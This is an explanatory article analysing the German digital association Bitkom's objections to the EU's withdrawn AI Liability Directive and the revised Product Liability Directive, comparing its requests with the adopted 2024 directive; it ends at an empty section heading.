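# Bitkom and the EU's AI liability rules: the withdrawn AI Liability Directive and the revised Product Liability Directive

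## Bitkom and the two liability proposals of September 2022

Bitkom, the trade association of the German digital industry, objected in late 2022 to two European Commission proposals on who pays when software or artificial intelligence causes harm. The Commission had published both on 28 September 2022. The first, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove a claim for damages against someone whose carelessness with an AI system had caused harm. Bitkom argued that existing law already covered such cases and that Europe needed no new liability rules. The second proposal was to replace the 1985 Product Liability Directive with a text that expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Bitkom called the extension to software sensible in principle but opposed applying it to AI and to stand-alone software, which is supplied separately from any physical product. The Commission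 withdrew the proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. The revised Product Liability Directive became law in 2024 as Directive (EU) 2024/2853 and covers both stand-alone software and AI.

Bitkom set out its objections in two German-language position papers, *Stellungnahme zum Vorschlag der Europäischen Kommission für eine Richtlinie zur Anpassung der …* (2022), dated 28 November, and *Stellungnahme zum Vorschlag der Europäischen Kommission für eine Richtlinie über die Haftung* (2022), dated 9 December. Both end with the same profile of the association. Bitkom counts more than 2,700 companies, a good 2,000 of them direct members, with yearly revenue of €190 billion from IT and telecommunications services alone, including €50 billion in exports. They employ more than two million people in Germany. Over 1,000 are mid-sized firms and over 500 are start-ups, but the membership also includes "nahezu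 alle Global Player", nearly all the large global technology companies. When Bitkom argues for small European developers, it is therefore also arguing for some of the world's largest software suppliers. Four in five members have their headquarters in Germany, 8% elsewhere in Europe, 8% in the United States and 4% in other regions. These shares are based on the number of companies and don't show how the €190 billion divides between German and foreign firms.

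### Fault, strict liability and the difficulty with AI

A person who suffers harm can usually sue on one of two legal grounds. Under fault-based liability, the claimant has to prove that the defendant breached a duty of care and that this breach caused the damage. Strict liability requires no breach, so a claimant harmed by a defective product has to prove only the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, however careful the manufacturer was. In both cases the claimant bears the burden of proof, which means losing on any disputed point they cannot prove.

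Strict liability is often no better for the injured person than fault-based liability. Li and Schütte point out in *The Proposed EU Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive* (2024) that a product defect can be harder to prove than a breach of duty, and that strict regimes may compensate fewer kinds of loss. The two forms of liability can also coexist. In Germany, the keeper of a car is strictly liable for accidents under the Road Traffic Act, but the victim may choose to sue the keeper for fault under the Civil Code.

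AI makes fault-based claims harder to prove. Wagner (2023), a professor of civil law at Humboldt University in Berlin, argues that AI differs from ordinary products because nobody fixes in advance the decisions its software makes in a given situation. An engineer can take apart a failed brake and say why it failed. With a machine-learning system, the victim has to show that the defendant's carelessness caused the system's output and that the output caused the damage. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) on AI liability is largely concerned with the first of these links. The Commission argued that opacity, autonomous behaviour and complexity can make it excessively difficult, or even impossible, for a victim to show that a particular human input led to a particular output.

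The Commission also made an economic argument. In a 2020 survey, liability was the most relevant external obstacle for companies that planned to adopt AI but had not yet done so, named by 43% of them. The Commission expected that, without EU action, judges would improvise and member states would legislate separately, and it pointed to national AI strategies in Czechia, Italy, Malta, Poland and Portugal that mentioned liability. The survey does not show that the firms worried about liability wanted claims to become easier, and Bitkom expected the directive to slow the spread of AI.

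### The 1985 rules and the doubt over software

The Product Liability Directive of 1985 gave people across the EU a strict liability claim against the producer of a defective product that injured them or damaged their property. A product was defective if it did not offer the safety that the public at large was entitled to expect. The directive did not cover property damage below €500. Claimants had three years to sue, and the producer's liability ended ten years after the product reached the market. A producer could avoid liability by showing that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states could remove that defence.

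The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) on defective products cites the Commission's 2018 evaluation, which found the 1985 directive effective overall but unclear on software and on devices that need software to function. The Commission's *Questions and answers on the revision of the Product Liability Directive* (2022) adds faulty updates, faulty machine-learning algorithms and essential digital services to the unclear cases. Most of those the Commission consulted wanted it to clarify that software is a product, but a majority of the industry respondents preferred non-binding guidelines to new legislation.

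### The AI Liability Directive, article by article

The directive would have applied to fault-based claims outside contract for damage caused by an AI system's output or its failure to produce one. It would not have created a new right to compensation. National law would still have defined fault and the kinds of damage that count, and member states could have kept rules more generous to claimants. The directive took its terms from the draft AI Act, the EU's general regulation on AI. A "provider" is roughly the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, and a "user" is the person or organisation that runs it, such as a hospital or an employer. A high-risk AI system is one in a category subject to the Act's stricter duties.

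**Article 3** dealt with access to evidence. The AI Act obliges companies to keep documentation and logs for high-risk systems, but its draft gave injured people no right to see them. Article 3 would have allowed a court to order the provider or user of a specific high-risk system to disclose relevant evidence. The proposal required a person still deciding whether to sue to ask the company first, be refused, and then present facts and evidence that made a claim plausible. A claimant who wanted evidence from someone outside the lawsuit first had to make all proportionate attempts to get it from the defendant. The court had to limit the order to what was necessary and proportionate, taking account of trade secrets, and could restrict who saw confidential documents.

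If a defendant defied such an order, the court would presume the breach of duty of care that the missing evidence was meant to prove, and the defendant would have to rebut that presumption. Refusing the initial, informal request would not trigger the presumption.

**Article 4** contained the presumption of causality, a rule under which a court treats a causal link as proved unless the defendant rebuts it. Its purpose, according to the European Commission's *Questions & Answers* (2022), was to spare victims a detailed account of how a given fault had led to the damage. It covered only the link between the defendant's fault and the system's output, and all of these conditions had to hold:

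1. The claimant had proved the defendant's fault, or the court had presumed it under Article 3. The fault had to be a breach of a duty directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred.
2. In the circumstances, it was reasonably likely that the fault had influenced the output.
3. The claimant had proved that the output, or the lack of one, gave rise to the damage.

The Commission illustrated the second condition with a duty to keep an AI system within a certain area of operation. If someone breaches that duty and the harm happens outside the area, the breach probably influenced the system's output. Failing to file documents with an authority would not meet the condition, even where the law requires them for that system.

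Only certain breaches of the AI Act by the provider of a high-risk system counted as fault for this purpose. They concerned the quality of training data, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security, and the duty to correct or withdraw a faulty system at once. A user of such a system was at fault if, for instance, it ignored the instructions or fed in data irrelevant to the system's purpose.

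Several exceptions narrowed the presumption further. In high-risk cases, it did not apply if the defendant showed that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the link. For all other AI systems, it applied only if the court found that proving the link would be excessively difficult for the claimant. It applied to private individuals only if they had materially interfered with how the system operated, or had failed to set its operating conditions when they were required and able to do so. Any defendant could rebut the presumption, for example by proving that its breach could not have caused the harm. The Commission stressed that the presumption did not reverse the burden of proof, since the claimant still had to establish the other parts of the claim.

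Article 5 of the proposed AI Liability Directive postponed the decision on strict liability. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page records that Parliament voted in 2020 for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems, in a resolution by the German conservative Axel Voss. Consumer organisations, citizens and academics who answered the Commission's consultation also favoured strict liability, combined with compulsory insurance, but most business respondents thought it disproportionate. The Commission chose to ease the burden of proof first and reconsider strict liability later, reasoning that the AI products most likely to endanger the public were not yet widely on sale. Member states would have had two years to transpose the directive into national law. Five years after that, the Commission was to report on whether certain operators should face strict liability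 and whether they needed insurance, with a new legislative proposal if appropriate. Bitkom objected to this review as well.

### What the product liability proposal would change

The Commission's other proposal, the revised Product Liability Directive, kept strict liability and widened its scope. Software, including AI systems, would count as a product whether it was stored on a device or ran in the cloud, and its developer would count as the manufacturer. Source code itself would not count as a product, and a recital exempted free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. Manufacturers would be liable for defects that arose after sale through updates or machine learning under their control. Claimants could also seek compensation for medically recognised psychological harm and for the loss or corruption of data, unless the data was used only for professional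 purposes, and the €500 threshold would be removed. Courts could order defendants to disclose evidence about any product, not only high-risk AI. They would presume a defect if the defendant failed to comply, if the product violated a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If technical or scientific complexity made proof excessively difficult, the claimant would need to show only that the product contributed to the damage and that it was likely defective or that a defect likely caused the damage. The manufacturer could rebut any of these presumptions.

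### A rejected job applicant under both proposals

In a press release reprinted by EUbusiness, the Commission gave discrimination in AI-assisted recruitment as an example of harm for which the AI Liability Directive would make compensation easier to obtain. Suppose that an employer buys a screening tool that scores applications and automatically rejects everyone below a threshold. The provider breached the AI Act's data-quality requirements by training the tool on past hiring records that included hardly anyone over fifty. The tool rejects a qualified applicant of fifty-six, who sues the provider. Suppose also that the tool counts as high-risk and that national law allows damages for this kind of discrimination.

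Without Articles 3 and 4, the applicant would have to prove that the training data was inadequate, although the provider holds the records. The applicant would also have to prove that the poor data lowered this particular score, which is harder and may require rerunning or retraining the model to see how it would have scored the same application. Finally, the applicant would have to show that the score led to the rejection and that the rejection caused a loss. Equality law may offer a separate claim against the employer, with its own rules of proof. However, *Why the algorithmic recruiter discriminates* finds that machine learning prevents complainants from establishing an initial case of direct discrimination.

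Under Article 3, the applicant could ask the provider for the relevant parts of the data records and, if it refused, ask a court to order disclosure. The applicant would still need enough facts to make the claim plausible, perhaps a pattern of rejections among older candidates. If the provider had been sued and disobeyed a disclosure order, the court would presume the data-quality breach.

Article 4 would then help the applicant link the breach to the score. The applicant would argue that the data-quality duty exists to prevent this sort of discrimination, and that a model trained on so few older people was reasonably likely to give one a lower score. If the court agreed, it would presume that the breach had influenced the score. The provider might answer that the applicant lacked a compulsory licence and would have failed whatever data the model was trained on. Or it might argue that the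 presumption should not apply because the records it had disclosed gave the applicant the means to prove the link. The Commission intended that exception partly as a reward for disclosure, but records are of limited use to someone who cannot pay a statistician to analyse them. Even with the presumption, the applicant would have to prove that the score caused the rejection and the loss.

The result changes if a recruiter reads the score and makes the decision. A recital excluded damage caused by a human assessment when the AI system had only supplied information or advice. Li and Schütte expect the same exclusion to apply to claims against doctors who misjudge a case when using a diagnostic tool. Since an employer can use the same software either to advise its recruiters or to replace them, whether the exclusion applied would have depended largely on how the employer had set up its hiring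 process.

The product liability proposal would not cover the applicant's loss, even though it treats the screening tool as a product. It compensates material losses that result from death or personal injury, damage to property, or the loss or corruption of data, and missing out on a job through discrimination is none of these. A medically recognised psychological illness after the rejection might qualify as personal injury, but the applicant would then have to show that the tool was unsafe, and the discrimination itself would remain uncompensated. One option in the Commission's impact assessment would have covered violations of fundamental rights, and the assessment gave discrimination by AI recruitment software as an example. The Commission chose a narrower option and left discrimination to other legislation.

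## Bitkom's objections to the AI Liability Directive

Bitkom responded to the proposed AI Liability Directive twice within two months, and its tone changed sharply. In a press statement on 28 September 2022, the day the Commission published the draft, Bitkom (2022) welcomed it as a first answer to basic questions about liability for AI. Susanne Dehmel, a member of the association's management, said that Germany needed legal clarity as quickly as possible if more companies were to use AI. Dehmel praised the draft for taking its definitions from the AI Act, leaving out strict liability and protecting trade secrets when courts order disclosure. Dehmel argued that without strict liability, developers and operators could limit their risk by acting responsibly.

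Dehmel's one criticism concerned a "Beweislastumkehr", a reversal of the burden of proof. Dehmel said that if nobody could establish whether a breach of duty had caused the damage, the court would presume that the company was at fault, and the company would have to prove "other plausible explanations". This misdescribes Article 4, under which the court would have presumed the causal link, not the fault. Article 4 also doesn't contain the phrase about plausible explanations. It lets the defendant rebut the presumption, and the Commission's explanation, reprinted by EUbusiness, gives the example of proving that something else caused the damage. The word "reversal" is easier to defend. The European Commission rejected it, but *The European AI Liability Directives* (2023), by Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina who wanted the proposals to go further, uses it for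 the link between fault and output, which the defendant would have had to disprove.

By 28 November Bitkom no longer wanted the directive. In a four-page paper, it called additional liability rules unnecessary and predicted they would "massively" slow the spread of AI. It still supported the shared definitions but complained that lawmakers had not finished the AI Act or settled what counts as AI. It now doubted that the directive would protect trade secrets well enough.

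Bitkom presented this as its long-held view, and its earlier papers support that. *Haftung für Künstliche Intelligenz (KI)*, from September 2020, claims in almost the same words that the law has no gaps. Bitkom (2021) argued that product liability already covered AI because it depends on how safe a product is, not on the technology inside. The friendly press statement is the exception. In 2020 Bitkom also warned that adopting all the changes then under discussion at once, including strict liability for AI and legal personality for AI systems, would be overregulation that could slow or even prevent the development of AI in the EU. In 2022 it repeated the warning almost word for word about a draft that introduced neither strict liability nor legal personality.

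Bitkom keeps both of its 2022 liability papers in a website folder dated May 2023, but no separate submission on the AI Liability Directive from that year has been found. Bitkom's *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, published in July 2023, is about the final negotiations on the AI Act.

### The claim that the law has no gaps

Bitkom bases its case on the claim that European and German law already has comprehensive liability rules for damage caused by technical devices. This is largely right about who may sue whom. Under the German Civil Code, anyone who negligently injures another person or damages their property must pay compensation, whatever tool was involved. The Commission did not dispute this, but argued that victims would be unable to prove the claims they already had. Bitkom did not answer that argument in its 2022 paper. *AI Liability* (Kullas and Harta, 2024), a policy brief for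 the Freiburg think tank cep, criticises much of the draft but accepts that AI's complexity makes it hard to identify who is responsible and to prove that they acted unlawfully.

Other industry groups shared Bitkom's view. The Federation of German Industries (BDI) took a more cautious version of it in its December 2024 paper *KI-Haftungsrichtlinie*, arguing that there is currently no gap in the law and that lawmakers should see how the EU's new digital laws work before adding to them.

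Bitkom opens its November paper by saying that questions about liability, above all, have made companies hold back from AI. This is technically consistent with the claim that the law has no gaps, since a legal system can have a rule for every case and still leave companies unsure how a court will apply it, or sure of the outcome but worried about the damages. But uncertainty about how courts would treat AI was one of the Commission's main reasons for acting, and Bitkom itself had asked for quick legal clarity in September. If liability questions hold companies back, leaving the law unchanged does not resolve those questions.

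The surveys don't support "above all" either. The Commission's figure of 43% comes from telephone interviews that the research firm Ipsos conducted with 8,661 companies in the EU for the European Commission (2020). It covers only the companies planning to adopt AI, 18% of the total. Among companies generally, the European Commission reported that 33% named liability as a major external obstacle, the same share as for data standardisation. Companies named internal obstacles more often, including difficulty in hiring skilled staff (57%), the cost of adoption (52%) and the cost of adapting operations (49%), according to the European Commission's *European enterprise survey on the use of technologies based on artificial intelligence* (2020). On average, only 7% of the companies in the sample took part. The interviews ended in March 2020, two and a half years before the draft appeared, so the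 respondents were not judging its rules.

Bitkom's figures measure companies' use of AI and their interest in it, not whether liability is an obstacle. In the September 2022 statement, Bitkom reported that 65% of companies saw AI as an opportunity but only 9% used it. The 2020 paper cites a survey of 503 German companies with at least 50 employees, of which 9.4% used AI and 64% were not considering it. Bitkom added that stricter liability would probably slow adoption further, but this was its own inference. The Commission's survey from the same year, conducted by Ipsos, found that 42% of companies in the EU used at least one AI technology, even though it included much smaller firms, which use AI less. Part of the difference may come from the question, since Ipsos asked about ten specific applications, from fraud detection to process automation.

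Surveys like these can show what managers regard as an obstacle, but not whether the law has a gap or whether a particular rule would speed up or slow adoption. A manager who names liability as an obstacle may fear a lawsuit, or may doubt that the firm could recover its own losses from a software supplier. A rule that helps claimants would make the first problem worse and the second better.

Neither side had firm evidence about the directive's economic effect. The European Commission estimated that it would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market in 2025, mainly by sparing companies from differing national rules. Bitkom gave no figure for the slowdown it predicted. Kullas and Harta argue that rules of proof may affect a company's profits but do not change its production costs or stop it from selling AI products across borders. They use this argument to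 question the EU's legal power to adopt the directive, but it also gives reason to doubt a massive slowdown. Not all businesses shared Bitkom's view. In the Commission's consultation, businesses, particularly small and medium-sized ones, supported easing the burden of proof more than strict liability, but they warned against shifting the burden completely.

### Disclosure and trade secrets

Since Article 3 covered only high-risk AI systems, Bitkom asked how an injured person could know that a system was high-risk. The Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv) raised the same problem on the same day. Its *Position Paper on AI Liability* (2022) gives the example of an employer whose software screens out job applicants in the background. The CE mark declares that a high-risk system meets the AI Act's requirements, but the provider of such software may put the mark in the accompanying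 documents, where applicants will not see it.

The natural remedy would have been a broader disclosure duty, the opposite of what Bitkom wanted. Kullas and Harta suggest considering disclosure for all AI systems, and Hacker calls the restriction to high-risk systems the biggest problem with the procedure.

Bitkom also found the phrase "relevant evidence" too vague for companies to foresee what they would have to keep. The draft covered only evidence already at a company's disposal, and according to a recital, a court might need only the parts of the records that could prove a breach of the AI Act. Hacker expects little extra work for providers because the Act requires most of this documentation anyway, but he notes that Article 3 as worded also covers evidence the Act does not require. In November 2022 the Act was still under negotiation, so companies could not yet know which records it would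 require. Bitkom's objection was fair at the time, but finishing the AI Act first would have resolved most of it.

Bitkom argued that the exact workings of an AI system will usually be a trade secret, so a court would have to refuse disclosure or take special measures to keep the information confidential. It complained that the draft did not define those measures. Article 3 leaves the choice to the court, but a recital gives examples, such as limiting who may attend the hearings or see the transcripts, and a company could challenge the disclosure order. Some national courts already work in a similar way. The Czech government told the Council of the EU in October 2024 that trade secrecy is no reason to withhold evidence in Czech proceedings, because special rules keep the evidence confidential. Hacker considers the risk to trade secrets real and recommends guidelines based on the long experience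 of American courts, which can excuse a party from revealing a secret or let it do so only in a specified way.

Bitkom also asked whether the safeguards covered source code, and wanted the law to distinguish between seeing code and having the right to use it. It then described inspecting the code as an unlawful use, which, taken literally, would prevent even a court-appointed expert from examining it. The draft does not mention source code, but a company that keeps its code confidential could normally rely on the protection for trade secrets.

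Bitkom also made a more modest request, that Article 3 expressly mention privacy and copyright, because training data may identify people or contain material that belongs to someone else. The draft already required courts to consider the legitimate interests of third parties. Naming privacy and copyright would have made that duty clearer, with little disadvantage to claimants.

Bitkom's most serious objection was that disclosure carried "considerable potential for extortion", especially where trade secrets were involved. Bitkom gave no example, but presumably had in mind a claimant who threatens to demand secret documents to force a settlement. Kullas and Harta worry that a company could instead use a disclosure request to learn about a competitor's product. They point out that such a request carries less financial risk than a lawsuit.

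To prevent abuse, Bitkom wanted claimants to show more than that the information might help their case. The draft's plausibility test already required more, and vzbv considered even that too demanding. It described an insurer whose fraud-detection software reads emotions less accurately in dark-skinned faces, a flaw that a customer could hardly document from outside. Hacker adds that claimants often fail to meet a similar threshold in discrimination law. He would keep the plausibility test for competitors and ask everyone else to show only that they suffered damage and that an AI system was involved. His proposal addresses the risk of abuse better than Bitkom's higher threshold for everyone, because a rejected job applicant, unlike a competitor, has little use for a provider's trade secrets.

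Bitkom was right that the draft did not explain how much a claimant had to show, but German law offered some guidance. Section 33g of the German Competition Act allows victims of cartels to demand evidence before they sue if they credibly show that they have a claim. The Federal Court of Justice ruled in April 2023 that a certain probability based on concrete evidence is enough to meet this standard. Kullas and Harta think the ruling would have helped courts interpret the AI directive, but they would have let each member state decide whether to allow disclosure before a lawsuit.

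### The presumption of causality

Bitkom objected that the draft set no standard for when it was "reasonably likely" that a defendant's fault had influenced an AI system's output. However, the recitals gave one example that met this condition and one that did not. Kullas and Harta regard these examples as a model for explaining the draft's other vague terms. Hacker calls the condition typical of factual presumptions in court, though he expects judges may need to hear from machine-learning experts.

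Bitkom also doubted that courts had enough experience to make this judgment. Judges know what tends to happen when a driver ignores a red light, but not when a developer trains a system on unrepresentative data. Czechia similarly said in its 2024 comments to the Council that it could not assess the conditions for the presumption without practical experience. But the same lack of experience hurts claimants under existing law. German courts accept prima facie proof of causation where events follow a typical course, and nobody can yet say what is typical for a new technology. Bitkom's objection therefore also weakens its claim that the law has no gaps.

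Bitkom also argued that presuming causation once fault is established did not fit existing liability concepts. German medical law has had a similar presumption for years. Under section 630h(5) of the Civil Code, if a doctor makes a gross error that is generally capable of causing the kind of injury the patient suffered, the court presumes that the error caused the injury. Article 4 of the directive did not require a gross error, so it would have helped claimants in more cases. But it would have presumed only a link between the fault and the AI system's output, while the medical presumption covers the injury itself.

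Another part of Article 4 suited German law better than some other legal systems. Belgium told the Council that its law does not require the breached duty to be one intended to protect the victim, a requirement it described with the German word "Schutznormtheorie".

Bitkom's best-supported objection concerns the exception for high-risk systems, which applied only if the claimant had access to enough evidence and expertise. Bitkom said that the draft did not explain how much was enough, and that a defendant would find it extremely difficult to prove what expertise a claimant could obtain. Kullas and Harta agree on both points. They add that the draft let only claimants request disclosure, so a defendant could not obtain the documents it might need to prove the exception. In their view, this violated the equality of arms that a fair trial requires.

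A company could show which logs and technical documents it had handed over, but could not easily show whether the claimant could pay someone to analyse them. Hacker asks whether "reasonable access" includes hiring an expensive expert and concludes that the recitals point against this without ruling it out. A clear answer in the text would have helped both sides. Even without the exception, a defendant could have rebutted the presumption.

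In some cases the presumption would not have helped the victim. Hacker imagines a bank that runs facial recognition software on footage of a robbery. The software wrongly identifies a customer, the bank's system automatically freezes her accounts, and she loses her home because she cannot pay her bills. Only a quarter of the training images showed women. The presumption could connect the developer's unbalanced data to the false match. The bank's fault was failing to have anyone check the result, but such a check comes after the output, so the bank could easily show that the software would have produced the same match anyway. The customer would need a presumption that a human check would have prevented the damage, which Article 4 did not provide. Belgium raised the same problem in the Council two years after the Commission published its draft.

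Claimants would also have had to pay for expert help to prove the fault before they could use the presumption. On the same day that Bitkom predicted a massive slowdown in AI, vzbv concluded that consumers would find it almost impossible to get compensation. Companies might have had legal and disclosure costs even when claims failed, but rules that so few victims could use seem unlikely to have held back AI as much as Bitkom expected.

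### Strict liability after a review

Bitkom objected to the review in Article 5 because it thought the Commission was reserving the power to introduce strict liability itself. In fact, the Commission could only have proposed a new law, which the European Parliament and the Council would have had to adopt.

Bitkom argued that AI is not dangerous in general and mostly compensates for human weaknesses, which reduces harm. In its view, the risk depends on how people use a system, so a company should not face greater liability merely because its product contains AI. In 2020, Bitkom had illustrated this principle with the strict liability of car keepers, which is the same for diesel, petrol and electric cars. It also pointed out that road and air traffic laws already covered self-driving cars and drones.

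This is a good argument against strict liability for every AI product, but Article 5 mentioned only certain AI systems. Hacker shows how lawmakers could distinguish between systems by use, as Bitkom itself demanded. He would impose strict liability on high-risk systems that should not harm anyone, such as self-driving cars and medical AI. Credit-scoring systems unavoidably disadvantage some of the people they rank, so he would allow only rebuttable presumptions for them. vzbv wanted strict liability at once, especially for high-risk uses, together with compulsory insurance. It compared self-learning systems to animals, whose keepers are liable because they cannot fully control them.

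In 2020 Bitkom had also relied on human oversight, describing AI systems mainly as assistants whose mistakes a person could correct before they did any damage. Human oversight offers little protection when staff simply follow the system's recommendation. Kullas and Harta cite research showing that people sometimes trust AI recommendations too much. They also cite a 2023 judgment of the European Court of Justice on the German credit agency SCHUFA. The court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the bank's own decision depends heavily on it.

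Bitkom believed that AI reduces harm overall, which is a question of fact. Article 5 of the proposed directive would have required the European Commission to set up a monitoring programme to inform the directive's review. The Commission planned to use the programme to collect information on incidents involving AI.

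## Bitkom's objections to the Product Liability Directive and the law as adopted

Bitkom at first opposed any change to the 1985 directive. In July 2021, fourteen months before the Commission published its proposal, Bitkom's *Product Liability for AI* called the revision premature and urged the Commission to halt it until lawmakers had finished the AI Act. By 9 December 2022, Bitkom had softened its position. It welcomed the attempt to adapt the rules to digital technology and called the extension to software "sinnvoll" (sensible). But it asked lawmakers to leave stand-alone software out of the directive and argued against including AI. If the Commission insisted on including AI, Bitkom wanted the directive at least to refer to the AI Act's definition.

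That left mainly the software inside physical products. Bitkom had noted in 2021 that courts already held manufacturers liable when faulty control software in a product caused damage, so it conceded little in December 2022.

Bitkom made two arguments against including AI that are hard to reconcile. It repeated its view that existing law already covered AI, but it also warned that wider liability would raise software prices, make European developers more cautious and even slow programs down, because manufacturers would run more security checks in the background. It gave no figures for these effects. If the old directive already covered AI, saying so in the new one would add little risk. The risk would grow only where the old directive had a possible gap, such as for programs that run in the cloud.

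### The case for leaving out stand-alone software

Bitkom mainly argued that strict liability is meant for sources of danger that can cause serious injury or damage to property. It said software can affect the physical world only as a component of a physical object. In support, it cited patent law, which it said excludes pure software unless the software takes some technical, material form. The comparison is weak because patent law governs which inventions deserve an exclusive right, not who should pay for an injury.

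The point about physical objects is mostly true of bodily harm, but it doesn't justify the exclusion. If a phone app miscalculates an insulin dose and the patient injects that amount, the syringe and the phone have worked properly and only the app is defective. If the law excluded stand-alone software, the patient would have no strict liability claim against anyone, although the injury is as serious as one from a faulty insulin pump.

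Bitkom also argued that much of the risk lies with users, because a security hole may become dangerous only through the way an operator runs the program, and the developer can hardly foresee what other software the operator will connect to it. In 2021 Bitkom had concluded that a manufacturer should bear strict liability only as far as it directly influences events, which in its view meant until the product reaches the market, or longer if a contract gives it that influence.

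Wagner draws the opposite conclusion about control. The more decisions a machine makes by itself, the less its user can do to prevent harm, so Wagner favours stricter liability for the producer, who designs the system and can improve it. This argument is persuasive for a self-driving car or a diagnostic program that a hospital can't alter. Bitkom's argument is better suited to business software that customers adapt heavily.

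The adopted directive deals with such cases through rules on control instead of a general exclusion. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes liable as its manufacturer. The original developer can avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market, unless the defect lies in software, an update or a connected service that the developer still controls. A court may also reduce the compensation if the injured person's carelessness contributed to the damage.

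Bitkom also raised concerns about open-source software, which volunteers often write and publish for anyone to use and change. It predicted that strict liability would impose unbearable risks on these volunteers and that they would stop offering their software. The Commission's draft already exempted non-commercial open-source projects, but only in a recital, an introductory paragraph that helps courts interpret a directive but is not itself binding. Bitkom reasonably asked for the exemption to appear in the articles. It also wanted to exempt companies that build open-source components into commercial products. This would have protected a different group, since those companies choose the components and earn money from the result.

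### What Bitkom asked for and what the law provides

The table compares Bitkom's December 2022 requests with the Official Journal text, EUR-Lex's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024). "Partly granted" means lawmakers changed the draft in a way that met a separate part of the request. They granted none of the ten requests in full.

| Subject | Bitkom's position in December 2022 | Directive (EU) 2024/2853 | Outcome |
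|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone software | Leave it out | Covers software however the developer supplies it, including as an online service | Refused |
| AI | Leave it out, or at least refer to the AI Act's definition | Covers AI systems; as in the draft, a recital treats "providers" under the AI Act as manufacturers | Refused |
| Open source | Exempt it in the articles, whatever the purpose of its use | Article 2 exempts it only if developed or supplied outside commercial activity | Partly granted |
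| Related services | Define the term more precisely | Keeps a broad definition, but a recital adds examples and excludes internet access | Partly granted |
| Psychological harm | Leave it out | Covers medically recognised damage to psychological health | Refused |
| Data loss | Compensate it only where the storage device is also damaged | Covers destroyed or corrupted data, except data used for professional purposes | Refused |
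| Disclosure | Reconsider the rules and clarify how courts will keep information from competitors | Keeps the plausibility test and the draft's approach to confidentiality | Refused |
| Eased proof in complex cases | Criticised the lack of a standard for complexity | Keeps the presumption and leaves complexity to the courts, with factors listed in a recital | Refused |
| Liability cap | Allow one | Article 15 rules out any limit by contract or national law | Refused |
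| Updates and time limits | Shorten the ten-year period for software; do not restart it with each update | Keeps ten years, but a recital says that ordinary updates do not restart the period | Partly granted |

Bitkom wanted to limit strict liability to clear cases of bodily injury and property damage, because psychological harm is hard to measure and to trace to a cause. The directive does little to meet this concern. According to a recital, psychological harm must be certified by a medical professional, affect the victim's general state of health and be serious enough that it could require treatment. The victim still has to prove the damage and, unless a presumption applies, its cause.

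On data, Bitkom argued that strict liability is easy to establish and should therefore protect only especially important interests. It added that data protection law, anti-discrimination law and ordinary liability law already penalised digital intrusions. But those laws mainly concern the misuse of personal data or discrimination, and a faulty backup program that deletes someone's photographs may involve neither. The final directive covers less than the Commission's draft, which excluded only data used exclusively for work. Under the adopted text, someone who loses an address book used for both private and business contacts can't claim.

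Bitkom objected to the disclosure rules on trade-secret grounds, as it had with the AI Liability Directive. It also feared that companies would have to choose between protecting their secrets and avoiding the presumption that their product was defective. But a company can ask the court to restrict access to the documents before it refuses to hand them over. The final directive also lets defendants demand evidence from claimants if they show why they need it to answer the claim.

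Bitkom was wrong to complain that the draft's rule for complex cases gave courts no standard for judging complexity. A recital listed several factors, including the technology involved (such as machine learning) and the difficulty of analysing the data. Bitkom's prediction that the rule would apply in most cases, because the average claimant does not know how a product works, was more justified. The final text does little to rule this out. Claimants have to explain why proof is excessively difficult but need not prove the difficulty. As in the draft, it can then be enough to show that a defect or causal link is likely, according to the summary by EUbusiness.

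Bitkom also worried about the rule that lets an injured person sue the importer when a product's manufacturer is outside the EU. It called the rule understandable from the victim's point of view but warned of considerable effects on trade. The adopted directive keeps the importer's liability. Without it, many victims would have to sue a manufacturer outside the EU.

### The €85 million cap

Bitkom wrote that Article 16(1) of the 1985 directive allowed a liability cap of €85 million, but that figure comes from section 10 of Germany's Product Liability Act. The article let member states cap a producer's total liability for death and personal injury caused by identical products with the same defect, provided the cap was at least 70 million ECU, the accounting unit that preceded the euro. Bitkom also did not mention that the German cap covers only death and personal injury, not property damage.

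Bitkom overstated the effect of losing the cap when it concluded that companies would be unable to insure themselves. Most member states never introduced a cap, and companies there could still buy product liability insurance. An insurer can limit what it pays under a policy even where the law doesn't limit what the company owes. The company then bears anything above the insured sum, which is a real risk for a small developer whose program runs on millions of devices.

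In *Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2025), its October comments on the German draft law, Bitkom accepted that the directive left Germany no way to limit liability. It still defended the cap as fair compensation for liability without fault, but now made the more moderate prediction that insurance would become more expensive and raise product prices. A year later it published a guide for companies on recognising, managing and covering AI risks, which it announced in *Wer haftet, wenn KI einen Fehler macht?* (2026).

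### Software updates and the ten-year period

Bitkom considered the 1985 directive's ten-year liability period too long for software, which developers must update and often replace much sooner. It also feared that each required update would count as a new release and restart the ten-year period, so a developer who conscientiously issued updates would never be free of liability.

The directive confirms that ordinary updates do not start a new liability period. Only a substantial modification does, which can happen through an update or through an AI system's continued learning. Lawmakers refused to shorten the basic period, and they extended it to 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear, ten years more than the Commission had proposed.

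A manufacturer can also be liable for not supplying an update that was necessary to keep the product safe, if it was able to supply it. Bitkom had objected to this in 2021, arguing that updates preserve a program's usefulness to the customer and are therefore a matter for contract law. It said that product liability protects other people, and that a manufacturer could protect them by issuing a warning, recalling the product or switching off a system's learning function. It added that business customers usually pay for maintenance tailored to their systems, and that manufacturers could not provide such maintenance to everyone as a legal duty.

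The final directive does not itself require anyone to supply updates, nor does it hold the manufacturer liable if the owner fails to install an update the manufacturer has provided. But a manufacturer that leaves a known, dangerous security hole open cannot defend itself by showing that the hole was harmless when the product went on sale. Bitkom's alternatives would not always protect the public, since a warning may never reach the person the product endangers.

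### How the text changed in the negotiations

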